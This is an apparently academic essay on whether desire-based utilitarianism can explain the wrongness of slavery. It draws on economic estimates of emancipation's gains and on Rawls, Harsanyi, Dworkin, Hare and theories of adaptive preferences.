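Historians of the American economy have long known that slavery was profitable and that crop yields fell after it ended. Some concluded that abolition was a moral gain but hurt the economy. Hornbeck and Logan argue that this conclusion leaves out most of the costs of production, because slaveholders did not have to pay them. They measure economic surplus, which is the value of what people produce minus the costs of production to everyone, including people forced to work.

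Their model considers one person moving from slavery to free work. Let *r* be what an enslaved worker costs the slaveholder each year, *w* a free worker's wage, and *c* what a year of slavery costs the enslaved person. Slaveholders use labour up to the point where it just pays for itself, so the person was producing *r* and now produces *w*. A free worker accepts a job only if the wage makes up for the cost of doing it, so the cost of the person's labour changes from *c* to *w*. The gain from emancipation is the change in output minus the change in costs:

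$$(w - r) - (w - c) = c - r$$

Hornbeck and Logan put *w* at $40 a year and *r* at $60, in 1860 dollars, averaged over adults and children. The $60 covers about $30 for the slave's keep and $30 for the slaveholder's profit, which the market price of slaves reflected. Their central estimate of *c* is $420. Emancipating one person therefore reduces output by $20 but reduces costs by $380, for a gain of $360. For 4 million people, that is $1.44 billion a year, or 35% of the country's GDP.

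Everything depends on *c*, which nobody ever had to pay and so nobody recorded. Hornbeck and Logan estimate it in three ways.

The lowest estimate uses what planters offered after emancipation. Some planters tried to hire freed people to keep working in gangs at the punishing pace plantations had forced on them as slaves. They offered about two and a half times the ordinary wage, or $100 a year, which was generally not enough. The estimate covers only the harder work and leaves out violence and the separation of families.

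Slaveholders controlled people's lives at all hours, so in another estimate Hornbeck and Logan add twice the free wage for the time when slaves were not working. This brings the cost to $180.

The third method uses the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from the extra pay people require to take dangerous jobs. If someone would accept a 1% higher chance of dying each year for a raise of 150% of their salary, the value is 150 times their annual income. For an income of $40 that is $6,000, which at 7% interest comes to $420 a year. Hornbeck and Logan assume only that people would often risk death to be free, not that most would rather die than be slaves. Many slaves did risk death by trying to escape, and some former slaves told interviewers that they would prefer death to going back.

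| How the cost is valued | Yearly cost per enslaved person | Gain as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for gang labour | $100 | 3.8% |
| Pay for gang labour and other hours | $180 | 12% |
| Statistical life at 100 times farm income | $280 | 21% |
| Statistical life at 150 times farm income | $420 | 35% |
| Statistical life at 200 times farm income | $560 | 48% |
| Statistical life at 150 times average US income | $1,365 | 125% |

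Hornbeck and Logan estimate a gain equal to a 4% to 35% increase in the country's productivity, or between 7 and 60 years of technological progress at the rate of the time. The range is wide because the methods count different things. The lower estimates are deliberately incomplete, and the higher ones might overstate or understate the cost. But all the estimates are gains, and even the lowest exceeds an earlier estimate of what the entire railroad network contributed.

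DanielLC argued similarly on the forum in 2013, without figures, that if slaves' work is worth the burden it places on them, somebody will hire them to do it after abolition. If the work stops, it probably wasn't worth that burden.

### The economy without slavery

Hornbeck and Logan look at one person at a time and set aside how the rest of the economy would adjust. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, modeled the whole American economy of 1860, county by county, to estimate what would have happened if slavery had disappeared.

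In the model, free workers choose where to live, what job to do and how hard to work based on what is best for themselves, while slaveholders make all these choices for enslaved workers based on what is most profitable. The model fits where people lived. Free workers tended to avoid malarial areas, for example, while slaveholders kept enslaved workers in them.

To estimate how much slaveholders took, Allen and colleagues used the records of US Army forts, which hired free workers and other people's slaves to do the same jobs. The army paid slaveholders 18% less than it paid free workers and fed the slaves itself. The economists infer from this that slaveholders kept about 82% of the value of what their slaves produced. They combined this figure with estimates of how readily workers change jobs and places to work out how productive and how pleasant each county must have been to produce the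 pattern in the census. They then ran the model again with everyone free.

The welfare of the formerly enslaved rises by 1,192%, meaning that a slaveholder would have had to pay them that much more to get them to agree to live and work as they did under slavery. Being free to choose how hard to work is equivalent to a 361% rise in wages, keeping all their earnings to a further 81%, and choosing their own job and home to another 55%. These gains multiply (4.61 × 1.81 × 1.55 is about 12.9), so the total is much larger than their sum.

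Free workers lose 0.7%, because freed people move to more attractive places and jobs and drive down wages there. Slaveholders' profits from slavery disappear. Total output rises by 9.1% because the freed workers can move North and into manufacturing and services, whereas it falls in Hornbeck and Logan's model. Even so, Allen and colleagues report that their estimate of the gain to the enslaved is near the middle of Hornbeck and Logan's range.

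Allen and colleagues call 1,192% a lower bound, since the model leaves out violence and humiliation. But it is an estimate of what full freedom would have been worth, and the freed people didn't get full freedom. When they compared the model with what happened after the Civil War, workers had changed industries much as it predicted, but Black Southerners had moved away less than it predicted. The economists suggest that family ties, racial violence and laws restricting Black workers may have kept them from leaving.

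### From dollars to desires

Neither study measures the strength of anyone's desires. Hornbeck and Logan say that their surplus is a sum of dollars, distinct from welfare or morality. In the last two rows of their table that use a multiple of 150, the cost of slavery rises from $420 to $1,365 when they value an enslaved person's life by the average American's income instead of a farm labourer's, although nobody's desire for freedom has changed.

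An enslaved woman might have been unable to raise the price of her freedom even if she wanted it more than anything else, because she had no wages and could hardly borrow against future ones. Her desire would look weak if we measured it by what she could pay, but enormous if we measured it by how much she would have to be paid to accept slavery. Hornbeck and Logan mention both facts, and conclude that the survival of slavery was no evidence that it was efficient. These facts also give desire theorists a reason not to infer the strength of people's desires from what they offer in a market.

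We can still use the figures to work out how wrong the conversion from dollars to desires would have to be to change the verdict. On the central estimate, an enslaved person bore costs of $420 a year and received $30 in keep, so freedom was worth $390 a year to them. Freeing them would lose the slaveholder $30 in profit. For the weighing to favor slavery, a dollar would have to matter more than 13 times as much to the slaveholder as to the slave. On the lowest estimate, freedom was worth $70 to the slave and the slaveholder's loss was still $30, so a dollar would have to matter only about two and a third times as much. Since slaveholders were far richer, an extra dollar probably mattered less to them, so correcting for this should strengthen the case against slavery.

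Allen and colleagues' results are similarly lopsided. There were between six and seven free people for every enslaved person in 1860. If each free person lost 0.7%, a percentage point would have to count about 250 times as much for a free person as for an enslaved one before free people's losses balanced enslaved people's gains. Free people had higher incomes, so a percentage point was worth more to them in money, but not 250 times more. This calculation leaves out the slaveholders' losses.

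The studies leave out desires on both sides. Mill thought slavery's supporters valued it less as a way of producing things than as a way of keeping social prestige and political power. Neither study puts a value on the desire to rule over others, and Allen and colleagues set aside the costs and benefits of status and violence. A preference utilitarian who counts every desire has to include these, unless, as Rawls held, a slaveholder's gains should have no weight.

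To model the desires of the enslaved, Allen and colleagues also assume that, without slavery, enslaved people would have made the same choices as free workers. This is reasonable, and there is more direct historical evidence for it. Hornbeck and Logan cite figures showing that after emancipation Black women cut their hours of paid or field work by 40% to 55%, and Black men cut theirs by 15% to 20%. Many of the women spent the time looking after their own homes and children. People also searched for relatives whom slaveholders had sold away. In judging which desires slavery thwarted, I would give this evidence at least as much weight as the dollar estimates, since it shows what people did as soon as they had a choice.

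### What if slavery had paid better?

This supports Hare's claim that slavery, as it actually was, fails the test by a wide margin. The verdict still depends on the facts, though. Better evidence can make us surer that slavery thwarted more desire than it fulfilled, but it cannot show that slavery would still have been wrong if it hadn't.

Hornbeck and Logan find that slavery was economically inefficient, but they calculate that it would have been efficient if slaveholders had been able to extract so much that the average slave sold for $5,600, about 13 times the price their figures imply. They add that it would still have been morally wrong, which they can say because they never claimed that surplus determines morality. Someone who holds the desire account of wrongness needs a further reason to reach that conclusion.

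This case is harder for Hare than Juba is. In Juba the slaves are better off than they would be free, so it isn't outrageous to suggest leaving things as they are. In Hornbeck and Logan's case, the slaves suffer exactly as much as they really did, and only the slaveholders' profits are larger. Hare's point about human nature doesn't help him, because the cruelty is already included in the $420.

He could reply that larger profits are not the same as stronger desires. A planter who makes a yearly profit of $390 from a slave instead of $30 doesn't want the money as badly as the slave wants to be free. That seems right when the profits go to a few rich planters, but they could also go to a great many people. To cancel the $1.44 billion gain from emancipation, the benefit would have had to be worth about $54 a year to each free person in the United States in 1860, or some 40% of the average income.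 Cheap cotton was never worth that much to anyone who merely wore it. But if the same benefit were shared among a billion customers around the world, it would come to $1.44 a year each.

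## Do the desires of slaveholders and sadists count?

If enough people want someone to suffer, their combined desires can outweigh the victim's, however weak each of theirs is. Suppose a thousand onlookers each have a desire of strength 1 to watch a man being flogged, and he has a desire of strength 900 to escape it. Flogging him fulfils desires totalling 1,000 and thwarts a desire of 900, for a balance of +100. Letting him go has a balance of −100. The flogging would be wrong with 899 onlookers but right with 901.

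The problem with the flogging case seems to be that the crowd's desire to see a man suffer counts in favour of flogging him at all, not only that many weak desires are added up. If the strongest single desire always won, the man's desire, with a strength of 900, would defeat each spectator's, with a strength of 1, but it would still lose to a sadist's desire with a strength of 901. We also don't always object to letting many mild desires defeat a few strong ones. For example, people who live near a popular festival might reasonably have to put up with the noise.

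Fyfe judged a cruel majority's desire by its effects on other desires. A more common approach is to leave such desires out of the calculation.

### Rawls on the slaveholder's gains

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected that the utilitarian case against slavery gives weight to the slaveholder's advantages, which he thought should have none. A utilitarian can argue that slavery is unjust because those advantages don't outweigh the slave's losses and the cost to society of an inefficient system of labour. Rawls didn't accuse the classical utilitarians of approving of slavery, and said it would be absurd to do so. The economic evidence suggests that slavery's costs far exceeded its gains, but on Rawls's view we don't need that evidence to know that slavery is unjust.

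The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Imagine self-interested people of roughly equal power who share certain institutions and want to settle which complaints about them are legitimate. They must first agree on principles for judging complaints, and those principles will bind them in future circumstances that they cannot foresee.
2. Each of them will therefore be as careful as someone designing an institution in which an enemy will choose their place. They will start from equal liberty and accept an inequality only if people in every position do better with it than without it. Gains in one position cannot make up for losses in another.
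3. Slavery fails this test because the slave does worse. The slaveholder would not accept the principle behind it either, if it might one day make him the slave.
4. The slaveholder therefore has no moral title to what he gains as a slaveholder. Those gains do nothing to reduce the injustice, so the slave's losses don't have to outweigh them.

Rawls allows that slavery might be excusable for a time, for instance if a society that inherited it has to dismantle it in stages, or if it replaced something worse. But he denies that it can ever be excused on the grounds that slaveholders gain more than everyone else loses.

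Rawls anticipates how a utilitarian might answer. The utilitarian could grant that slavery is always unjust as most people understand justice, but hold that principles of justice are only generally correct and matter because following them usually satisfies the most desire. In an unusual case where slavery would satisfy more desire, it would be right for the same reason that justice is usually right. On this view, most people are mistaken about such a case, but their mistake is useful because it protects valuable rules. Hare later took much the same view of Juba.

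In reply, Rawls says that anyone who argues this way commits a "moral fallacy". If you complain that an arrangement we share is unjust, I can't defend it by saying that it satisfies the most desire overall. Rawls adds that a slaveholder who recognised that his position was unjust would show this partly by not wanting its advantages, so a legislator would be wrong to count those advantages.

The last point covers only slaveholders who see that slavery is unjust, and many sincerely defended it. A utilitarian can also object that Rawls assumes what he needs to prove, since utilitarians use the weighing to decide whether the slaveholder has a right to his gains. Rawls's procedure does build in a standard of fairness, but his account of how people reason about injustice seems accurate, particularly in the case of sadism. Nobody would tell the man who was flogged that the crowd's enjoyment partly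 offset his pain, and most people would think it made the flogging worse.

A utilitarian could respond by assigning no value to satisfactions that violate the principles of justice. Rawls thinks this would change the theory's "inspiration altogether as a moral conception". Utilitarians set out to derive principles of justice from desires, but they would now need those principles to determine which desires count.

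### Removing ill will

In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi nevertheless excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argues that our obligations to others rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person, however great, cannot oblige me to help him hurt someone else out of spite. In his view, a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality does not, so its desires don't count. In the flogging case, this removes the onlookers' 1,000 and leaves a balance of −900, however large the crowd grows.

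This is hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. If so, satisfying a cruel want does the cruel person some good, and a person of goodwill has some reason to satisfy it, though usually a much stronger reason not to. Harsanyi could deny that cruel satisfactions are good for anyone, or say that morality ignores that part of a person's good, but either reply relies on something besides what people want.

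Resentment may not belong on the list. Suppose an enslaved man resents his master and wants him to lose his fortune. Harsanyi's rule excludes this desire along with the sadist's, which seems unfair, but we could count it only by saying that the man's resentment is justified. Harsanyi recognised this problem. In a note, he mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we need to respect only people's legitimate interests but gave no clear formal test for legitimacy. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward for utilitarians, but he left the matter for another occasion.

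His rule also fails to exclude the desires of most slaveholders. A planter who wants people to pick his cotton without pay may bear them no ill will, and might be just as pleased with a machine. His desire for unpaid labour therefore still counts in full.

### Removing what people want for others

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued instead that only personal preferences should count, not external ones. According to BLTC Research's website about utilitarianism, a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. On Dworkin's view, my wish to be rich counts, but my wish that you be poor does not.

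His reason was that counting external preferences is a kind of double counting. Suppose two patients need the last hospital bed. The first wants it with strength 8 and the second with strength 6, but the second has five friends who each have a desire of strength 1 that he get it. If every desire counts, the second patient wins by 11 to 8 because he is popular. Nobody here is malicious, so Harsanyi's rule would not change the result. The totals would be the same if the five were strangers who wanted the bed to go to someone of their own race.

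Ng also argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, whether kind or malicious, when that concern leaves their own welfare unchanged. But an onlooker who enjoys the flogging gains some welfare, so that enjoyment would apparently still count.

Counting the friends' wishes is not obviously double counting. If every demand has a claim, as William James thought, then each of the five friends' desires counts once. It is double counting only if what happens to a patient should depend on his own stake in it, and not on how other people feel about him. Dworkin thought so because he held that people have a right to equal consideration and respect. That principle is attractive, but we can't derive it by adding up desires.

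A utilitarian can consistently give weight even to external preferences that seem to conflict with utilitarianism itself. A Nazi who wants the preferences of Jews to count for nothing rejects the rule that everyone counts equally, so it may seem that a theory founded on that rule cannot give his wish any weight. But a utilitarian who weighs his wish along with everyone else's still counts everyone equally. If the Nazi's wish won, the result would be appalling but not contradictory.

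Dworkin's rule also excludes many good desires. A mother's wish that her daughter recover from an illness doesn't count because it is about what happens to someone else, although few things matter more to the mother. But the planter's desire for unpaid labour appears to be personal, since it concerns what he gets.

The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences" and tried to justify it by appeal to people's own preferences. An envious man may be ashamed of his envy and wish he were rid of it. People also tend to put spiteful wishes aside when they have to defend a decision in public. Ignoring such wishes respects what these people want on reflection, so it doesn't require an outside standard. But this argument gives no reason to ignore the wishes of a crowd that is proud of its cruelty. We could say instead that we count preferences out of respect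 for people, and so shouldn't count those that show contempt for people. That would exclude the crowd's wishes, but the theory would then rest on respect for people as well as on what they want. Filtering out desires that depend on ignorance or bad reasoning would exclude all sadistic desires only if they all depended on such mistakes.

The table shows whether each desire counts under the three main tests. Under Rawls's test, a desire does not count if satisfying it depends on a claim that violates the principles of justice.

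| Desire | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| An onlooker wants to see a man suffer | no | no | no |
| A planter wants unpaid labour | yes | yes | no |
| An enslaved man, out of resentment, wants his master to lose his fortune | no | no | yes |
| A mother wants her daughter to recover | yes | no | yes |

Rawls's test gives the most plausible answers, and only it excludes the planter's desire. But to apply it, we must already know that slavery is unjust. So someone who holds that acts are wrong because they thwart desires can't use the test to explain why slavery is wrong. Rawls avoids this problem because he explains the wrong by what people could agree to, rather than by the desires that remain.

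### Two people and a book

Meddling desires cause problems even when nobody is cruel and the stakes are small. In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that two very modest principles, one respecting people's preferences and the other their liberty, can conflict. The first is the Pareto condition, that an outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. The second is that each person should have the final say over at least one choice in their own life.

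Sen and Williams return to this result with their case of Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book and wants even more for Ms B not to read it. In the full version, Ms B has a meddling desire too. She wants to read the book but wants even more for Mr A to read it, perhaps because she thinks it would do him good. There is one copy, which only one of them can read.

Suppose Mr A's desire not to read the book has strength 4 and Ms B's desire to read it has strength 6, and each of their desires about the other has strength 10. The table shows the total strength of the desires each outcome fulfils.

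| Outcome | Mr A | Ms B | Total | Total for desires about one's own reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 14 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Mr A reads it | 10 | 10 | **20** | 0 |
| Ms B reads it | 4 | 6 | 10 | **10** |

If the choice is between Mr A reading the book and nobody reading it, a liberal will let Mr A decide. He would rather not read it, so it is better that nobody does. If the choice is between Ms B reading it and nobody reading it, Ms B should decide. She would rather read it, so it is better that she does. But both of them would rather have Mr A read it than Ms B, so by the Pareto condition it is better that he reads it than that she does. The ranking is circular, so every outcome is worse than some other.

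Adding up all the desires avoids the circle, but it implies that Mr A should read a book he doesn't want to read and Ms B should go without one she wants to read. One could reply that they are free to agree that he will read it and she won't. It is hard to object if they do, but the total is 20 whether or not Mr A has agreed.

If we count only their desires about their own reading, Ms B reads the book and Mr A doesn't have to. This is the liberal answer, and it fits Dworkin's rule. But both of them prefer a different outcome, so we have to give up the Pareto condition for people's actual preferences. Harsanyi's theorem depends on a version of that condition, so once he removes some preferences, his derivation of utilitarianism no longer applies to people's actual preferences, although it could still apply to those that remain.

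Some economists with utilitarian sympathies have accepted changes of this kind. Sen and Williams report that James Mirrlees would ignore Mr A's unhappiness about Ms B's reading if Mr A could decide not to be unhappy about it. This has some appeal in the flogging case too, since the onlookers could probably decide not to mind missing the flogging, but the victim couldn't decide not to mind being flogged. Peter Hammond goes further. He redefines "utility" to take account of rights, and accepts that it may then have little to do with individual preferences. Sen and Williams reasonably ask how far a theory can go in this direction and still be utilitarianism.

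### Hare's decision to count everything

Hare counted sadistic and external desires. He asked what people would want if they were prudent and well informed, not whether their desires were decent. This suited his method, because excluding sadistic desires at the start would have required a moral judgement that he had not yet justified from the logic of moral words.

Fanatics pose a problem for this approach. Hare's chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963) concerns people, mainly fascists, who trample on the interests of others in pursuit of an ideal. Hare's argument about debt relied on the creditor's unwillingness to go to prison himself. But a fanatic might believe so firmly in harsh treatment for debtors that he would accept prison, and a Nazi might sincerely agree to his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare accepted at that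 time that such people could escape his argument.

He later tried to close the gap by treating ideals as another kind of desire. The Nazi's ideal then gets weight in proportion to its strength, but no extra weight for being an ideal or for being his. It is no longer enough that the Nazi would accept his own persecution, because his ideal must be stronger than all the desires it would thwart combined.

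In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Hare accepts that if a Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh all the suffering this would cause them, his desire ought to prevail. But Hare thinks that we will never meet such a person, and that obviously no actual Nazi had desires that strong. He explains our horror at this conclusion the same way he explains our horror at Juba. Similarly, he argues that a sadist's victim usually suffers more intensely than the sadist enjoys it, that sadists can often find other pleasures or even a cure, and that letting them have their way would have enormous side effects.

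These replies work better against one fanatic than against many people with milder desires. In Germany in 1933, there were more than a hundred other people for every Jew. If all of them had wanted the Jews gone, their desires would have outweighed the Jews' desires to stay even if each was only about a hundredth as strong. They did not all want it, and Hare could also point to the side effects. But none of the thousand onlookers at the flogging is a fanatic, since each wants it only with strength 1.

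The suggestion about other pleasures also fits better with a theory that counts pleasure than with one that counts desires. Suppose we hire an actor to fake the flogging, and the crowd believes it is real. Onlookers who came for the thrill get what they wanted. But if the crowd wanted a man to really suffer, we have thwarted their desires, even though they go home happy. The balance is then 900 − 1,000 = −100, compared with +100 for a real flogging.

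Hare never settled how to treat external preferences, such as a wish about what the neighbours eat or do in bed, and in *Moral Thinking* he called this "unfinished business". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that imagining yourself as another person might mean taking on only their preferences about their own experiences. This would exclude the wishes of meddlers, but not a sadist's wish for the experience of watching someone suffer. It is also hard to see how the meaning of "I" or "ought", on which Hare relied, could favour this reading.

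Hare defended his view again in a reply to J. L. Mackie in Frey's *Utility and Rights* (1984). He imagines that Tom is consumed with desire for Ann, who has only a slight preference not to sleep with him just now. Say his desire has strength 9 and hers strength 2. Ann has a right to refuse, and Hare admits that granting her this right shows more concern for her than for Tom. As with the flat prohibition on slavery, he justifies the right by the benefits of people generally accepting a firm principle, in this case one against rape.

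Hare's example makes Ann's side look weaker than it is. Her slight preference is about whether to sleep with Tom tonight. If he forced her, he would also thwart her desire not to be forced, which is likely to be among the strongest she has. So in almost any real case, the totals would favour Ann even without a general rule. But Hare still counts Tom's desire as a reason for the rape, one that other desires must outweigh, whereas Rawls would give it no weight.

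## What if people have come to want their own subjection?

Excluding the slaveholder's desires does not help an enslaved woman who has no desire to be free. Critics of desire accounts often object that oppression can change what its victims want.

1. An act is wrong because of the desires it thwarts, so the less it thwarts, the less wrong it is.
2. Oppression can weaken or remove its victims' desires for the things it denies them.
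3. Nobody can thwart a desire that no longer exists.
4. Therefore, other things being equal, the more thoroughly oppression trains its victims, the less it wrongs them.

Most people would say the opposite, that teaching someone to accept slavery adds a further wrong to enslaving them.

In the earlier example, the enslaved woman's desires for freedom, her family and safety from beatings had a total strength of 17. If the slaveholder freed her and hired workers, his only unsatisfied desire would be to own a slave, which had a strength of 3. Freeing her is therefore best as long as her desires for what slavery denies her total more than 3. If a lifetime of slavery wore them down to 2, a maximiser would have to recommend keeping her enslaved.

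Sen and Williams observe that people living under severe oppression may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may have had no experience that would prompt them to desire it. They also raise a problem for a more modest view, on which something matters only if somebody wants it, but not in proportion to how much they want it. On that view, freedom could be enormously important to a woman who wants it only faintly, then become worthless as soon as she stops wanting it.

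John Stuart Mill described this kind of training in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He wrote that men want the woman closest to them to be "not a forced slave but a willing one", so they bring girls up to believe that the ideal woman submits and lives for others. But Mill did not conclude that women were content. Many were already petitioning for the vote, and he said nobody could know how many more silently wanted it, since girls learned to suppress such wishes.

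### Sour grapes

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a shortage of options has shaped it. The social theorist Jon Elster wrote one of the most influential accounts in *Sour grapes*, an essay for Sen and Williams's collection. The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are not worth having. People relieve the tension of wanting things they can't get by thinking less of those things. According to Elster, they do so without choosing to or noticing, through a causal process that takes place "behind my back".

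He distinguishes this from the practice of Stoics and Buddhists, who deliberately try to want only what they can have. People who adjust deliberately usually try to see more good in what is available, whereas the fox belittles what isn't. Adaptation also tends to go too far, so that people end up wanting even less than they could have had.

Learning is also different from adaptation. A farm labourer who moves to the city may come to prefer it because he now knows what it is like. But if he would prefer the countryside again as soon as he returned, he has probably just got used to wherever he was. A man who misses a promotion and tells himself that his superiors fear his ability has a false belief, not an adaptive preference. His preference adapts if he decides that the top job isn't worth having, because he has then changed what he wants.

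Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation. The political theorist Steven Lukes had suggested that the greatest power over people is the power to give them the desires you want them to have. Elster doubts that rulers can usually do this deliberately. Resignation benefits rulers, but he thinks people become resigned because it spares them frustration.

He proposes a rough test for whether preferences are autonomous, meaning the person's own. Suppose someone's options change from one set to another. Let *P*₁ stand for their strict preferences with the first set and *P*₂ for their strict preferences with the second. Then there should be no *x* and *y* for which

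$$x \, P_1 \, y \quad \text{and} \quad y \, P_2 \, x$$

When people's options change, they may reasonably become indifferent between things they used to rank, or draw distinctions they never needed before, but their preferences shouldn't reverse. Elster imagines a man whose preferences fail this test. While free, he would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard to being a prisoner or even to being free.

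A simpler sign that a want is autonomous is that the person knows she is free to act on it or not. A lack of alternatives then can't be why she has it. By this standard, an enslaved person who says she would rather stay has told us little until she is free to leave. But Elster admits that he has no general definition of an autonomous want, and he can only list ways in which wants fail to be autonomous.

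He uses the idea against utilitarianism by asking whether the Industrial Revolution was a good thing. Suppose people in pre-industrial Britain wanted little and got most of it. Industry then made them richer but also made them want much more than they had. The invented figures below show how well each way of life satisfies people's desires.

| | Pre-industrial life | Industrial life | A richer industrial life |
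|---|---|---|---|
| By the desires people had before | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| By the desires people had afterwards | 2 | 7 | 12 |

A utilitarian who only ranks the options has nothing to recommend, because people preferred the old life when they had their old desires and prefer the industrial one now that their desires have changed. A utilitarian who measures satisfaction must recommend the old life, since people's satisfaction was 10 then and is only 7 now. Elster finds this unacceptable. People lost some satisfaction because they had stopped resigning themselves to their situation, and he thinks a large gain in autonomy must sometimes be worth a small loss in welfare. He concedes that his argument has a gap, since a utilitarian could discount people's frustration as irrational if it arose only because they expected too much.

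Emancipation raises the same problem. Freed people may begin to want land, schools and the vote, and a hostile government may refuse them all three. They could then have more thwarted desires than when they expected nothing, but it would be absurd to count that against freeing them.

### Accounts that look at what people settle for

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, is less concerned with whether preferences are autonomous than with how they can hide deprivation. Deprived people may be used to inequality, see no prospect of change and accept the established order as legitimate. It then makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems possible, to avoid disappointment. But a measure of satisfied desire will understate how deprived they are. Sen thinks that great inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived", and that it is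 a serious mistake to infer from a lack of protest that nothing is wrong.

Sen's main example is inequality within families. People had reported that a typical woman in rural India, if asked about her own welfare, would either find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Yet India had only 93 women for every 100 men, compared with 102 in Africa. Sen calculates that about 30 million more women would have been alive in India if it had had the African ratio. He proposes judging how well people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do or be, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness and reading.

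The missing women are terrible evidence of neglect, but they are not in themselves a problem for desire accounts, because women who died for lack of food or medicine presumably wanted to live. Desire accounts would have difficulty with women who survived on less than their brothers and truly wanted no more.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes someone a little like this in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. She earned less than the men and had no chance of moving up to their jobs, but she seemed to accept this as the way things were. Nussbaum calls such preferences deformed, and argues that a theory that takes all existing preferences at face value can't support radical criticism of unjust institutions. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity and control over one's environment,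 and holds that governments owe everyone a minimum level of each, whether or not they ask for it. People can choose not to use these capabilities, as when someone with enough food decides to fast.

Serene Khader, another American philosopher, writes about development work in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we would expect the person to give it up in better conditions. She avoids defining these preferences as failures of autonomy, because that encourages outsiders to discount what deprived people think. She also intends her idea of flourishing to allow for cultural differences.

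The table applies the three definitions to four preferences.

| Preference | Elster | Nussbaum | Khader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who missed a promotion decides the top job isn't worth having | adaptive | acceptable | acceptable |
| A monk with plenty of food trains himself to want little | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| A girl who never gets an equal share comes, without noticing, to want her brothers to eat first, and goes hungry | adaptive | deformed | adaptive |
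| A man wants to be a slave because slaveholders conditioned him to | manipulated | deformed | adaptive |

*Adaptive preferences* (2020) separates accounts meant to explain well-being from political accounts meant to help reduce oppression, and argues that each kind should learn from the other. Someone who explains wrongness by thwarted desires has trouble using either. If the girl's preference is suspect because hunger is bad for her whatever she wants, something other than desire explains what is wrong. Elster's definition doesn't mention what is good for people, but his argument about industry gives weight to autonomy as well as satisfaction.

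### Do deprived people stop minding?

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a 1944 survey of Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. According to *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017), the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out the survey, which was India's first on public health. Nearly half of the widowers rated themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Widows in Bengal often had little to eat and few people to look after them, so Sen took their answers as evidence that they quietly accepted their situation.

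The gap is striking, but self-ratings don't measure how ill the widows were. Even if they were as ill as the widowers or worse, the survey would not show that they had stopped *wanting* to be healthy. They may have believed they were well, or that aches and tiredness were normal. On Elster's distinctions, that would be a mistake about their situation, not an adaptive preference. A desire account can handle it easily, because illness thwarts a desire for good health whether or not the person realises she is ill. Sen's widows are a much bigger problem for anyone who measures welfare by how people feel.

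Sen later made a similar argument about Indian states. People in Kerala were the most literate in India and lived the longest, but they also reported the most illness. People in Bihar, which had very poor schools and clinics, reported the least. Americans reported each disease even more often than Keralans did. Sen argued that this was because people with better education and health care are better at recognising when they are ill.

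If deprivation generally made people overlook illness, we might expect poorer people to report less of it than their richer neighbours. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this using a national household survey from the first half of 2014, and found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. They also describe an earlier study by S. V. Subramanian and colleagues, which used three national surveys conducted between 1995 and 2004 and found that people with no education were about 2.5 times as likely as those with education beyond secondary school to report having been sick in the last 15 days. In a study of Kerala, however, the households that spent most were 41% more likely to report illness than those that spent least. Easier access to health care could explain such gaps, according to the study.

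Together, these results make it unlikely that poverty usually keeps people from noticing that they are unwell. They don't rule out partial adaptation. If poor Indians are much sicker than rich ones, they could report more illness and still overlook much of it.

There is some evidence about wants as well as health. Elster discusses a finding from *The American Soldier*, a large study of the US Army in the Second World War, that soldiers were more frustrated with the promotion system in the branches where promotion was more common. Two explanations fit this finding. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had made these soldiers expect too much. Elster suggests that they may have started to want promotion only when it became a realistic possibility, which would mean that soldiers elsewhere had adapted to their poor chances.

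### Were enslaved people content?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that slaves lose everything in their chains, "even the desire to be rid of them", and come to love their servitude. Jorati (2024), in *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments*, shows that opponents of slavery commonly said it damaged the mind. They were answering the racist claim that Black people were inferior by nature and therefore suited to slavery. Many abolitionists accepted the claim of inferiority but said slavery was the cause.

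The Quakers John Woolman and Anthony Benezet said that people who work only for a master have no reason to become industrious. Benjamin Franklin said in 1789 that a man used to moving "like a mere machine" at someone else's will loses the power of choice. The Scottish philosopher James Dunbar wrote that slavery eventually wears away people's natural love of liberty, and that they come to see themselves almost as their rulers do. An anonymous writer who described himself as a former slave asked in 1788 whether it would be surprising if a person whom everyone scorned should "come at last to despise himself".

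Very little of this describes contentment. Dunbar also thought that slavery produced hatred, envy and a desire for revenge. An English author of 1760 said that anyone would be apt to rebel if treated as slaves were. The lexicographer Noah Webster divided most slaves into the "indolent" and the "villanous", and said that violent passions drove people to throw off their restraints and take revenge. These writers are also unreliable witnesses. Jorati complains that most of them accepted their opponents' stereotypes too readily, when the behaviour often had a better explanation. Even Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, saw that enslaved people might steal because property laws protected everyone but them.

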